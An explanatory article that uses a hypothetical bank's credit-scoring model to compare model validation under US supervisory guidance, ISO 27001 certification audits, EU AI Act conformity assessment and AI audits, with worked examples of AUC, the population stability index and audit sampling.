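# How AI audits differ from model validation, ISO 27001 audits and regulatory conformity assessments

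## Four assessments and the questions they ask

AI assurance means giving people good reason to believe claims about AI systems and the organisations that build or use them. An assessor compares evidence with stated criteria, and somebody else relies on the result. Four kinds of assessment often serve this purpose, and people easily confuse them.

Model validators ask whether a model performs as expected for its intended use and what its limits are. Auditors working to ISO 27001, the international standard for information security management, ask whether an organisation protects its information as the standard requires. A conformity assessment under the EU's 2024 AI Act determines whether a system that the Act classes as high-risk meets its requirements. AI auditors ask whether an organisation's claims and practices about AI risk hold up against the evidence.

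The answer to one of these questions can be yes when the answer to any other is no. For example, a model can predict well even if half the staff have permission to copy the customer data behind it. A bank with excellent security can also use a poor model to decide who gets a loan.

### A bank and its scoring model

A hypothetical bank with $50 billion in assets lends to households in the United States and the European Union. Its data scientists built a model, trained on the bank's past loans, to score applicants for consumer loans and mortgages. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that the applicant will fail to repay, and the bank's software converts that probability into a score. The model doesn't generate text or images, and the bank doesn't sell it to anyone.

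A validation group that had no part in building the model reviews it, and a model risk committee approves it for use. The lending department then grants loans to applicants who score above a cut-off and marks applications that score below it for refusal. Two of the bank's own rules matter to an assessor. The validation group must sign off every new version of the model before it goes live, and a loan officer must review every refusal before the applicant is told.

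### What an assessment consists of

Every assessment has an object, criteria, evidence, an assessor, a conclusion and a user of that conclusion. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a joint glossary from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC.

The object is whatever the requirements apply to. ISO/IEC allow it to be almost anything, including a product, a process, a set of data, a person, an organisation or a claim. The criteria are the standard, law, policy or claim against which the assessor judges the object. An auditor needs them before starting because they determine which information to collect. For example, an assessor can't answer "Is the scoring model good?" without criteria, but can answer "Did the model rank last year's borrowers more accurately than the model it replaced?", which uses the old model's accuracy as the criterion.

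The glossary places several steps between evidence and conclusion. Someone reviews whether the evidence is adequate, and someone decides whether it shows that the object meets the requirements. A statement is issued only if that decision is favourable. Readers easily overlook that the statement has a limited scope. For example, a security certificate for the bank's data centre is not evidence about its loan officers' laptops. The assurance a statement conveys also carries no legal guarantee of its own.

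The table sets out four of these parts for the bank. In it, "management system" means the set of policies, roles, processes and records that an organisation uses to pursue an objective such as information security.

| Assessment | Object | Criteria | Typical evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model validation | The scoring model | Its intended use and the bank's performance thresholds | Design documents, test results, predictions compared with actual defaults | Fit for use, fit within limits, or in need of change |
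| ISO 27001 audit | The bank's management system for information security | The ISO 27001 standard | Policies, records, interviews | A certificate for a stated scope, or a list of failings |
| Conformity assessment (EU AI Act) | The scoring model as a high-risk AI system | The Act's requirements for such systems | Technical documentation, test results, quality management records | The system meets the requirements, or does not |
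| AI audit | The bank's AI systems, records and practices | The bank's own claims, or a standard chosen beforehand | Records, interviews, direct access to systems | Findings on each claim or requirement |

### Parties, certificates and accreditation

The value of a conclusion to its user depends partly on who reached it. In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses itself or its own product. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest as a user, such as a customer checking a supplier. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user in what is being assessed.

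The label depends on who controls the work. A consultant who performs an internal audit for the bank and under its control is still doing first-party work by ISO/IEC's definition, and so is the bank's validation group, however separate it is from the data scientists. The glossary also counts regulators who protect consumers as second parties, because they represent users' interests. On that reading, a public authority that inspects the scoring model on behalf of borrowers is a second party, although the bank has no power over it.

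Testing is the narrowest of the activities that go into an assessment. A tester follows a procedure to measure one or more characteristics of the object, such as the scoring model's error rate on last year's loans or the difference in error rates between men and women. A document that gives such results for a particular model in a particular configuration is a technical evaluation report. The tester may add an opinion on whether the results meet a requirement, but the measurement alone does not determine what error rate the bank should tolerate.

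Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets the requirements. The glossary's term for an organisation's statement about itself is declaration, and it has no term for a statement by a second party. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessing body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. The bank can therefore hold an ISO 27001 certificate, but the accreditation belongs to the firm that issued it. In the EU, a national accreditation body grants this recognition. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, describes accreditation as the last level of public control in the system.

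### Validation, conformity assessment, audit

Some of the confusion between the four assessments comes from their names. "Validation" is the most confusing, because the bank's own staff use it in two senses.

To machine-learning engineers, validation is a stage in building a model. They usually fit the model to training data and use separate validation data to check its performance and adjust the settings that training does not fix, such as the number of decision trees the model may combine. They keep testing data aside for an independent check at the end. The definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act follow this usage.

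The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal banking agencies, describes validation as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and limitations. The guidance places developers' own tests, even those on data the model has never seen, under model development. Validators review those tests and may use them as evidence. A data scientist who reports that "we validated the model on a 20 percent hold-out sample" may therefore be describing sound engineering, but is not describing what bank supervisors mean by validation.

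Standards bodies use "validation" in a third sense. ISO/IEC define validation as confirming that something is plausible for a specific intended use, and verification as confirming that it is true. When applied to claims, validation concerns a future use, while verification concerns past events or existing results. An assessor would validate a bank's claim that its model will work for applicants in Portugal, where the bank opens next year, and verify its claim that the model scored 400,000 applications last year.

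"Conformity assessment" has a wide meaning and a narrow one. ISO/IEC uses the term for any demonstration that an object meets specified requirements, including testing, inspection, certification and accreditation. In the EU AI Act, it means the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. ISO 27001 certification is therefore a conformity assessment only in the wide sense. The same is true of AI management system certification, which ISO/IEC (2025), a standard for the bodies that certify these systems, describes as a third-party conformity assessment activity. A company with this certification could truthfully advertise that its AI management had passed a third-party conformity assessment, but a reader who knew only the AI Act would wrongly conclude that the company's AI had been assessed against the Act's requirements.

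Even in the narrow sense, a conformity assessment need not involve an outsider. The Act's definition of "substantial modification" refers to the initial conformity assessment "carried out by the provider". In the same article, however, a "conformity assessment body" is always a third party. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* is largely about complying with the Act but uses the wide definition, so even specialists have to check which sense is meant.

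"AI audit" is the least precise of these terms. Some people use it for a bias test, in which an analyst compares a model's decisions or errors across groups of people. Others mean a certification audit of an AI management system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a whole company. It defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The paper's reason for this broad scope is that risk arises from software, hardware and governance together, so an assessor who examines only one component can draw a false conclusion about the organisation.

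That definition fits the bank, but the paper's main proposal, the frontier AI audit, does not. A frontier AI audit is a third-party audit, with access to non-public information, of a company that develops general-purpose AI within about a year of the state of the art. The bank's model only scores loan applicants, so it is far outside that category. Readers therefore learn very little from an announcement that the bank "has had an AI audit" unless they know what was audited and against which criteria. The audit could have been a week of statistics on approval rates or months of interviews and record checks.

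### One date, or the time between two dates

Evidence also differs in the time it covers. If the validation group tests version 4 of the scoring model on 3 March, the results are point-in-time evidence because they concern one version on one date. A log of every version that went live between January and December, with each sign-off date, is period evidence.

The difference matters most for controls, the measures an organisation uses to limit a risk. The bank's rule that no version goes live without a sign-off is a control. An auditor can judge its design by reading the rule and asking whether it would prevent unreviewed releases if everyone followed it. The text of the rule doesn't show whether people did follow it. To judge the control's operating effectiveness, meaning whether it worked as designed throughout the period, the auditor has to use the log to compare the date of each sign-off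 with the date of each release. If two of the year's eleven releases were signed off only after going live, the control was well designed but did not operate effectively.

Point-in-time findings also go out of date, some faster than others. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a frontier AI system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. The bank's model changes less often, but the Federal Reserve has banks monitor performance in light of changes in products, clients and market conditions, any of which can make a model unreliable even if nobody has altered it. Standards bodies address this problem through what ISO/IEC call surveillance, the systematic repetition of assessment activities to keep a statement of conformity valid.

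### Why all four reach the bank

Model validation applies to the bank through guidance from its American supervisors. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and this bank has 50 billion. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates, which includes credit scoring. It covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, and it excludes generative AI. Failing to follow the guidance does not by itself bring supervisory criticism, but unsafe practices or violations of law that stem from poor management of model risk can bring supervisory action.

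The EU AI Act also covers the bank's model, which it treats as a high-risk AI system. The Act's *Annex III* lists systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give an example very close to the bank's model, a numerical score based on payment behaviour and income that supports decisions on consumer credit or a mortgage.

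The limits of the category are less intuitive. Under the European Commission's draft, a system meant solely for travel loans would fall outside it because such loans are not an essential service, but the bank would have to demonstrate that sole purpose to the authorities. A model that only monitors borrowers after the bank has granted the loan would also fall outside the category. A bank may well own two models built from much the same data, only one of which needs a conformity assessment.

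Under the EU AI Act, the bank is a provider even though it doesn't sell the model. A provider is a party that develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and putting into service includes supply for one's own use in the Union. The bank is also a deployer, which is a party that uses a system under its authority. The EU has postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so the bank still has some time. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), acknowledges that technical standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were running late.

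The bank chooses to have an ISO 27001 audit because its scoring model depends on the financial records of every loan applicant, and because business partners that exchange data with the bank want a certificate before they connect their systems.

No rule requires this bank to undergo an AI audit, but someone may still want one. Suppose a pension fund that buys the bank's mortgages asks whether loan officers review every refusal. Neither validation of the model's predictions nor a security certificate would answer that. A conformity assessment would cover whether the system allows a person to oversee it, but not whether the officers reviewed the refusals last year. The fund needs an auditor to draw a sample of refusals and check whether each one was reviewed.

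## Model validation: does the model work for its intended use?

American supervisors have had guidance on credit-scoring models since at least 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners how to review them. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on model risk, which bankers usually call SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's letter number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC's bulletin of that date, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the 1997 document. The new guidance has no separate passage on credit scoring.

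The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which accompanies letter SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7. The law firm Davis Polk describes it as more principles-based than its predecessor. For example, SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 sets no interval. The timing instead depends on the model's purpose and method, how often developers change it and what data the bank has.

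The agencies treat every model as a simplified picture of reality. A model's assumptions make it useful but also limit it. Validators try to work out what those limits are, how much they matter for the bank's decisions, and whether the model needs to change.

### What counts as a model, and how much it matters

SR 26-2's definition of a model includes credit scoring but excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The rule that marks an application for refusal if its score is below the cut-off is therefore probably not a model, although moving the cut-off by 20 points could change the outcome for thousands of people. A good validator would still ask about the cut-off, because SR 26-2 also covers how a bank uses a model's output.

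SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models. SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. The narrower wording matters for models that make decisions about people.

The agencies say that overall model risk depends on a model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the constraints on its data. Materiality combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can often measure by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is qualitative, and a model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that does neither.

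Suppose the bank uses the scoring model to decide on 6 billion dollars of new loans a year. The model's exposure is high, and its purpose is important because the bank uses it to control credit losses. The bank may also have an equally complex machine-learning model that forecasts how many customers will phone the call centre on Monday. The two models could have similar inherent risk, but a bad call-centre forecast means that some callers wait longer. The bank could reasonably classify the call-centre model as immaterial, list it, and check occasionally that nobody has started using it for something more important. The scoring model warrants much more rigorous work.

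Banks also have to consider models together. If the scoring model and the model that sets the bank's reserves for bad loans use the same income data, an error in that data will damage both. Validators who review each model separately could easily miss this.

### Conceptual soundness

Validators first examine how the developers built the model. They assess and document its design, its main assumptions, the judgments behind it, the choice of data and the developers' tests. SR 26-2 states that model development "is not purely a technical exercise", and validators therefore spend much of this review questioning people's decisions.

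The developers trained the scoring model on the bank's past loans, so the data include no applicants the bank refused. Suppose loan officers used to refuse almost everyone who had been in a job for less than a year. The model could learn about such applicants only from the few the officers approved, perhaps because they had a large deposit or a long history with the bank. Its estimates for other people in new jobs might then be far too optimistic. A validator would ask how the developers dealt with this gap in the data, and might recommend that officers not rely on the score for that group.

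The developers also decide what counts as default. If they define it as being 90 days behind on payments within the first year, the model estimates the likelihood of that event. It may rank personal loans well and still poorly predict whether a 25-year mortgage will default in its eighth year.

Validators can compare the design of some models with an accepted theory, but this is hard with a machine-learning model because no economic theory explains why it should combine its inputs in a particular way. SR 26-2 therefore accepts other methods, such as measures of interpretability and comparisons with other models. A validator can check how the estimated likelihood of default changes when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. If a higher income often raises the estimate, something may be wrong with the model or its data. The validator can also fit a much simpler statistical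 model to the same loans. If the simple model does nearly as well, the bank has little reason to accept the extra inherent risk of a more complex one.

The developers' own tests are also part of the evidence. For a credit model, the usual test is an out-of-sample test, which uses held-out loans. It is generally easier to pass than an out-of-time test, which uses loans from a different period. Loans from the same years share the same interest rates and job market, so a model can look accurate only because those conditions haven't changed.

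Validation generally comes before first use, but SR 26-2 allows exceptions for reasons such as an urgent business need. In that case, the bank should tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider controls, such as a cap on how much it lends using the model. This bank's sign-off rule allows no exceptions.

### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what happened. For a credit model, the two main checks are whether it ranked borrowers correctly by risk and whether its probabilities were about right.

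The usual measure of order is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a lower score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose the bank follows 1,000 loans for a year and 50 of the borrowers default. Pairing each borrower who defaulted with each who did not gives 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. If the defaulter had the lower score in 36,100 of those pairs, and there were no ties, the AUC is 36,100 / 47,500 = 0.76. Random scores would give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Credit teams often report the Gini coefficient instead, which is twice the AUC minus 1, or 0.52 here.

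The bank's own thresholds determine whether 0.76 is good enough, because SR 26-2 doesn't set a measure or a minimum. A validator might compare it with the previous version's AUC or the figure the developers reported before launch. A fall from 0.82 to 0.76 would need an explanation even if the bank's minimum were 0.70.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can hide a costly mistake. Suppose the model had estimated an average default probability of 2.5 percent for those 1,000 borrowers. The bank would have expected 25 defaults but had 50. The AUC would still be 0.76, but the bank would have charged too little interest to cover its losses. Developers may be able to fix this by recalibrating the model, which corrects the level of the probabilities without changing their order. If the order is wrong, they may have to redevelop the model.

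In lending, outcomes analysis covers only the applicants the bank accepted, because the bank never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. The bank can therefore tell from the data whether the model accepted too many bad borrowers, but it can tell very little about how many good ones the model rejected. The bank also has to wait for outcomes. If it defines default over one year, it won't have full results on the loans it made in March 2026 until March 2027.

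### Ongoing monitoring and the stability index

The bank can partly make up for that delay through ongoing monitoring, which checks whether changing conditions have made the model unreliable. Many banks track the population stability index, which measures how much the distribution of current applicants' scores differs from that of an earlier group. A bank can calculate this index without knowing who defaulted.

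An analyst divides the scores into bands and works out what share of applicants falls into each. The earlier group supplies the expected shares and the current group the actual ones. The index is the sum over all bands of:

(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bank drew its bands so that each held a quarter of the applicants when it launched the model, and this quarter's applicants have shifted towards the lower scores.

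| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.133 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution is negative and a gain in one band can't cancel a loss in another. The index would be zero if the shares had not moved, and here it is about 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little change, one between 0.10 and 0.25 means a moderate shift that should be investigated, and a higher one means a large shift. These thresholds are industry custom and do not appear in SR 26-2.

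The bank knows that current applicants score differently from those who applied at launch, but it doesn't know why. Perhaps it has started to advertise to students, who have short payment histories. The model may be scoring them correctly, and the bank may not need to do anything. Or perhaps a software update now records missing incomes as zero, and many of the scores are wrong. The index could be 0.13 in both cases, so the analyst has to look at the inputs one by one and talk to the people who run the application form to find out what changed.

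The index doesn't show the direction of the shift. It would be the same if 40 percent of applicants were in the highest band and 15 percent in the lowest, with the shares of the two middle bands also swapped. It also doesn't depend on the number of applicants. With only 20 applicants, the shares in the table would mean 8, 5, 4 and 3 people, which chance could easily produce, but chance would not plausibly explain the same shares among 20,000.

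Most importantly, the index does not measure accuracy. The AUC may not have moved when the index is 0.13, and the model may be failing even when the index is near zero. For example, if unemployment rises sharply, applicants may look the same on paper as last year's but default twice as often. The bank therefore needs the index for early warning, and it needs outcomes analysis to find out whether the model's predictions were right.

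The Federal Reserve says an effective monitoring plan may also include procedures for responding to problems. One response is an overlay, in which people adjust the model's output without changing the model. For example, a bank might add one percentage point to the predicted default probability of every applicant in a region where a large employer has closed, until the developers have enough new data to refit the model.

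### Effective challenge

None of these calculations helps much if the validators can't get anything changed. Supervisors therefore ask for effective challenge, which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes at any stage of a model's life.

Suppose a validator at the bank suspects that the model underestimates defaults among self-employed applicants. The validator needs expertise to see that the developers averaged income over two years, which hid the bad months. If the validator's bonus depends on launching the model by June, the validator will be strongly tempted to call the problem minor. If the head of lending can launch the model over the validator's objection, even a correct finding may have no effect.

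SR 26-2 does not require a separate validation department. Under the guidance, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, though the agencies warn about conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. This flexibility makes sense for a bank where only a handful of people understand the model. It also makes validation harder to judge from outside, because recognising a rigorous review takes more expertise than checking whether a separate department exists. If the bank's validators approved all eleven of last year's versions without requesting a change, the developers may have been excellent or the validators may have been timid. Records of recommendations, responses and exceptions, which SR 26-2 mentions as a use of good documentation, would help an outsider tell which.

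Validation starts before launch and continues while the model is in use. It is part of a wider system of governance that includes policies, clear responsibilities and an inventory of models. Internal auditors may check whether the bank follows its own policies. The system also covers products the bank buys. For example, a credit bureau may not reveal how it compiled the payment histories it sells, but a bank that buys them still has to consider whether they are accurate and fit for the purpose.

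### The limits of the American guidance

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks above the $30 billion threshold, but it can also be relevant to a smaller bank whose models are unusually widespread or complex. It contains no enforceable standards. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the American Bankers Association welcomed the revision as practical.

Supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, so their authority depends heavily on how that term is defined. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint final rule on the definition and on Matters Requiring Attention, the notices in which examiners tell a bank to correct a problem. The OCC (2026) said it wanted to focus supervisors on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee objects to recent policies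 that set a higher threshold for supervisory criticism, because they could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse.

The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act with some autonomy) because both are new and changing quickly. A commentary in American Banker criticized the exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves. The agencies promised to issue a request for information (a formal invitation to comment) on banks' use of AI. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned.

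By June, bank examiners had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that in October three federal regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks. Their umbrella group had published questions and risk tiers for examiners, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September.

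On 4 November the OCC went further in *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework for its examiners. The agency now uses "super intelligence" for what US law has called artificial intelligence, in line with a recent executive order. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and customer service, and is mainly about generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests that banks may classify risk by the possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and how much agency the bank gives the system, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

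This fills part of the gap. The framework gives OCC examiners a common structure but, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no new requirements for banks. It is not joint guidance from all three agencies. It also does not change how the bank's scoring model is treated, because a footnote confirms that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic. If the bank added an AI agent that collected documents, ran the scoring model and sent out refusals, the score would still come under SR 26-2, but the agent would not.

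The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. The principles took effect in May 2024 for banks of any size that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models. Like the American guidance, they ask for independent validation and effective challenge, but their definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, and they do not exclude generative AI. They also ask banks to consider similar controls for complex decision rules that are not models but have a material effect on business decisions. They require a named senior manager to take overall responsibility for model risk management, whereas SR 26-2 lets the bank decide who is responsible for what.

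### Where a validation report stops

A good validation report on version 4 of the scoring model would give the bank strong reasons to use that version for consumer loans and mortgages, within stated limits. But the agencies accept that material model risk can remain after rigorous validation, and that even an accurate model can be high-risk if people misuse it. If the lending department starts to set credit card limits with the same score, the report does not cover that use. The validators may discover the new use through monitoring, but only if someone tells them or they check for it.

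The report also covers only part of how the bank reaches a decision. The bank's wider model governance may produce records of the loan officers' reviews, but those are separate evidence.

A more basic limit is that validation may not cover harm to applicants. SR 26-2 defines model risk by its financial consequences, so wrongly refusing creditworthy people counts mainly as lost business. The guidance doesn't discuss discrimination. The bank must still obey the laws against discrimination in lending, and it can ask its validators to compare error rates between groups. But readers can't assume the validators did this just because the report concludes that the model is fit for use.

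The reader also cannot assume that the bank protects its applicants' data well, because validators normally have no reason to check who can download it.

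## ISO 27001 audits and their AI counterpart, ISO 42001

An ISO 27001 auditor would ask who can download the applicants' data, but would spend more time on how the bank decides who should have access and how it finds out when the wrong person has it. The bank's arrangements for doing this, across all the information it wants to protect, are its information security management system. The certificate covers that system, not any particular server or model.

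### Why auditors examine a management system

Suppose a technician inspects every server at the bank on 3 March and finds no known security flaws. On 10 March a researcher announces a serious flaw in the database software that holds the loan records. The inspection was accurate, but the bank can no longer rely on it. Even if the bank repeated the inspection every week, a newly announced flaw could go unnoticed for days.

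Auditors therefore check whether somebody at the bank reads such announcements, judges how serious each flaw is for the bank, installs the correction and checks that it worked. A bank that does this reliably has a fair chance of coping with flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

The introduction to the current edition of ISO 27001 (ISO/IEC, 2022) lists an organisation's objectives, processes, size and structure among the influences on its security arrangements, and says that all of them will probably change over time. This bank may open a branch in Portugal or move its loan records to a cloud company. A fixed list of security measures would suit it badly after a few years, and would never have suited a ten-person software firm. ISO 27001 can apply to both because each organisation assesses its own risks and chooses its own measures.

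The weakness in this argument is that people can follow a careful process and still decide badly, for example by documenting a risk thoroughly but underestimating it. An auditor who finds a good process can reasonably expect fewer bad decisions, but only studies of certified firms can show whether those firms have fewer breaches.

### What ISO 27001 requires

An organisation that claims to conform to ISO 27001 has to meet every requirement in the main part of the standard, but it can choose which part of itself the requirements apply to. It must put this choice, called the scope, in writing, after considering what customers, regulators and others require of it and where its work depends on other organisations. For example, if a cloud company stores a bank's loan records, the bank has to consider that connection even though it doesn't run the cloud company's computers.

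The bank then assesses the risk that information within the scope could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Applicants' payslips lose confidentiality if an outsider reads them, recorded incomes lose integrity if someone changes them without permission, and loan records lose availability if nobody can open them for two days. Every risk needs an owner who is accountable for it. The bank estimates how likely each risk is and how bad the consequences would be, then compares the result with a limit it has set.

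Many organisations do this with scores from 1 to 5, although ISO/IEC do not prescribe a method. Suppose the bank multiplies likelihood by consequence and accepts any risk that scores 6 or less. One risk is that data scientists who have left can still log in to the training data store. The bank gives this a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 4, so the risk scores 12 and the bank has to act.

The bank's options, as listed in ISO/IEC (2024), a companion standard for firms that certify organisations to ISO 27001, include removing the source of the risk, making it less likely, sharing it through insurance or a contract, and keeping it by informed choice. The bank decides to close accounts automatically on a person's last working day and to have managers check the access list every quarter. It estimates that these measures will reduce the likelihood to 1 and the score to 4. The head of data science,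 who owns the risk, approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

If the bank had set its limit at 12, it could have left the old accounts alone, because the standard doesn't fix a limit. An auditor can ask whether the bank applied its limit consistently and whether the limit fits its security policy and its legal and contractual requirements, but a bank that tolerates more risk than its competitors can still conform.

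The bank compares its choices with the 93 controls in Annex A of the standard to avoid overlooking a measure. The previous edition, from 2013, had 114. According to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the list is shorter mainly because the drafters merged 56 old controls into 24. They also added 11 new ones, on subjects such as cloud services and data leakage. The 2013 edition described its list as comprehensive, while the current one describes it as a list of possible controls, and organisations may add their own.

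The bank records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability. It lists the controls the bank considers necessary, its reasons for including them, whether it has implemented them, and its reasons for leaving out any control in Annex A. Some companies publish theirs. In Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2025), the entry for access rights describes how the company should grant, review, change and remove them. The company marks the control as applicable, gives its risk assessment and a contractual obligation as reasons, and says it has implemented it. The entry doesn't show customers how often managers review the access list or how many old accounts they found in the last review.

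The remaining requirements are meant to keep the system working. The bank must audit itself at planned intervals, using auditors who can be objective about the work they examine. Top management must review the system, including the results of those audits and of the risk assessments. When something goes wrong, the bank must correct it, look for the cause and keep a record of what it did. The practitioners' website ISO27001security lists 14 items of documentation explicitly required for certification.

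### The three-year certification cycle

A consultant could write those documents in a month even if nobody at the bank followed them. Certification bodies, the firms that audit management systems and issue certificates, therefore examine a system's design first and then its operation. They follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), a standard on the competence, consistency and impartiality of bodies that certify management systems of any type. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), by the American accreditation body IAS, summarises the process.

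The bank first tells the certification body what scope it wants, which processes it has outsourced, and whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certification body may decline the application. If it accepts, it uses factors such as the bank's size, number of sites and complexity to work out how long the audit should take, and records its reasons. The cycle might then run as follows.

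| Step | Date for the bank | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | January 2027 | Auditors review the documents and judge whether the bank is ready for stage 2 |
| Stage 2 | March 2027 | Auditors gather evidence on whether the system operates and is effective |
| Decision | 1 May 2027 | People who took no part in the audit decide whether to certify |
| First surveillance audit | By 1 May 2028 | Auditors check selected parts of the system |
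| Second surveillance audit | During 2029 | Auditors check selected parts again |
| Recertification audit | Early 2030, before the certificate expires | Auditors examine whether the whole system still conforms and is effective |

In stage 1, the auditors also check whether the bank has begun its internal audits and management reviews. They report areas of concern that could later become formal failings, and the bank gets time to deal with them. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch people work and read records. Audits of AI management systems follow the same process. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, writes from experience at the certification firm Schellman that stage 1 of these audits typically takes one or two days and stage 2 one to three weeks.

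If the auditors pick 20 people who left the bank last year and find that three still have working accounts, they record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a specific requirement, and set out the evidence. They must not suggest the cause or the solution, because they would then have to judge their own work at the next visit. The bank has to find the cause itself, such as a personnel system that doesn't notify anyone when a contractor leaves.

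A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. The bank must correct every major nonconformity before it can be certified. If the certification body can't verify the corrections within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the bank needs only an acceptable plan to fix it, so a newly certified bank may still have known weaknesses.

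Surveillance audits take place at least once a year and need not cover the whole system. The auditors always look at internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes and what the bank did about earlier failings. They can also come at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint. If the bank no longer meets the requirements or refuses an audit, the certification body suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the bank still hasn't solved the problem by the end of the suspension, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope. A business partner who received a copy of the certificate in 2027 should therefore ask the certification body in 2029 whether it is still valid.

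### How much a sample can miss

The auditors looked at 20 of the people who left the bank. Suppose 300 people left last year and 15 of them can still log in. An auditor who picks 20 at random has about a 35 percent chance of missing all 15. A sample of 60 reduces that chance to about 3 percent, but the auditor has many other controls to examine in the same few weeks. IAS's list of required contents for every audit report includes a disclaimer that the auditors worked from a sample of the available information.

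Certifiers can reply that the sample tests the bank's own checks. Managers at the bank should review the full access list every quarter, and its internal auditors should check that they do. The certification body also comes back every year. If the bank learns of three forgotten accounts, it has to find out why it missed them, which will normally lead it to others.

Sampling is good at detecting common failures but much weaker at detecting rare ones. If only one of the 300 former employees can still log in, a sample of 20 has about a 7 percent chance of including that person, and a thief may need only one account.

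### How the scope limits a certificate

The bank proposes the scope, and this affects the meaning of a certificate more than anything else in the process. ISO/IEC allow a management system to cover a whole organisation, certain sections or functions of it, or one function across a group of organisations. Compare two scopes that this bank could choose:

- "Operation of the payment card call centre in Dublin"
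- "Development and operation of consumer and mortgage lending systems, including credit scoring, at all sites"

Under either scope, the bank could truthfully say it holds an ISO 27001 certificate. Under the first scope, however, the auditor might never have asked who can read the training data. Only the second would give useful assurance to a business partner who sends the bank payment histories for the scoring model.

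The scope can also shrink. If the lending department keeps failing its audits, the certification body can remove it from the certificate and leave the rest in force. The narrower certificate is accurate, but a customer who doesn't compare the old scope with the new one could easily miss the change.

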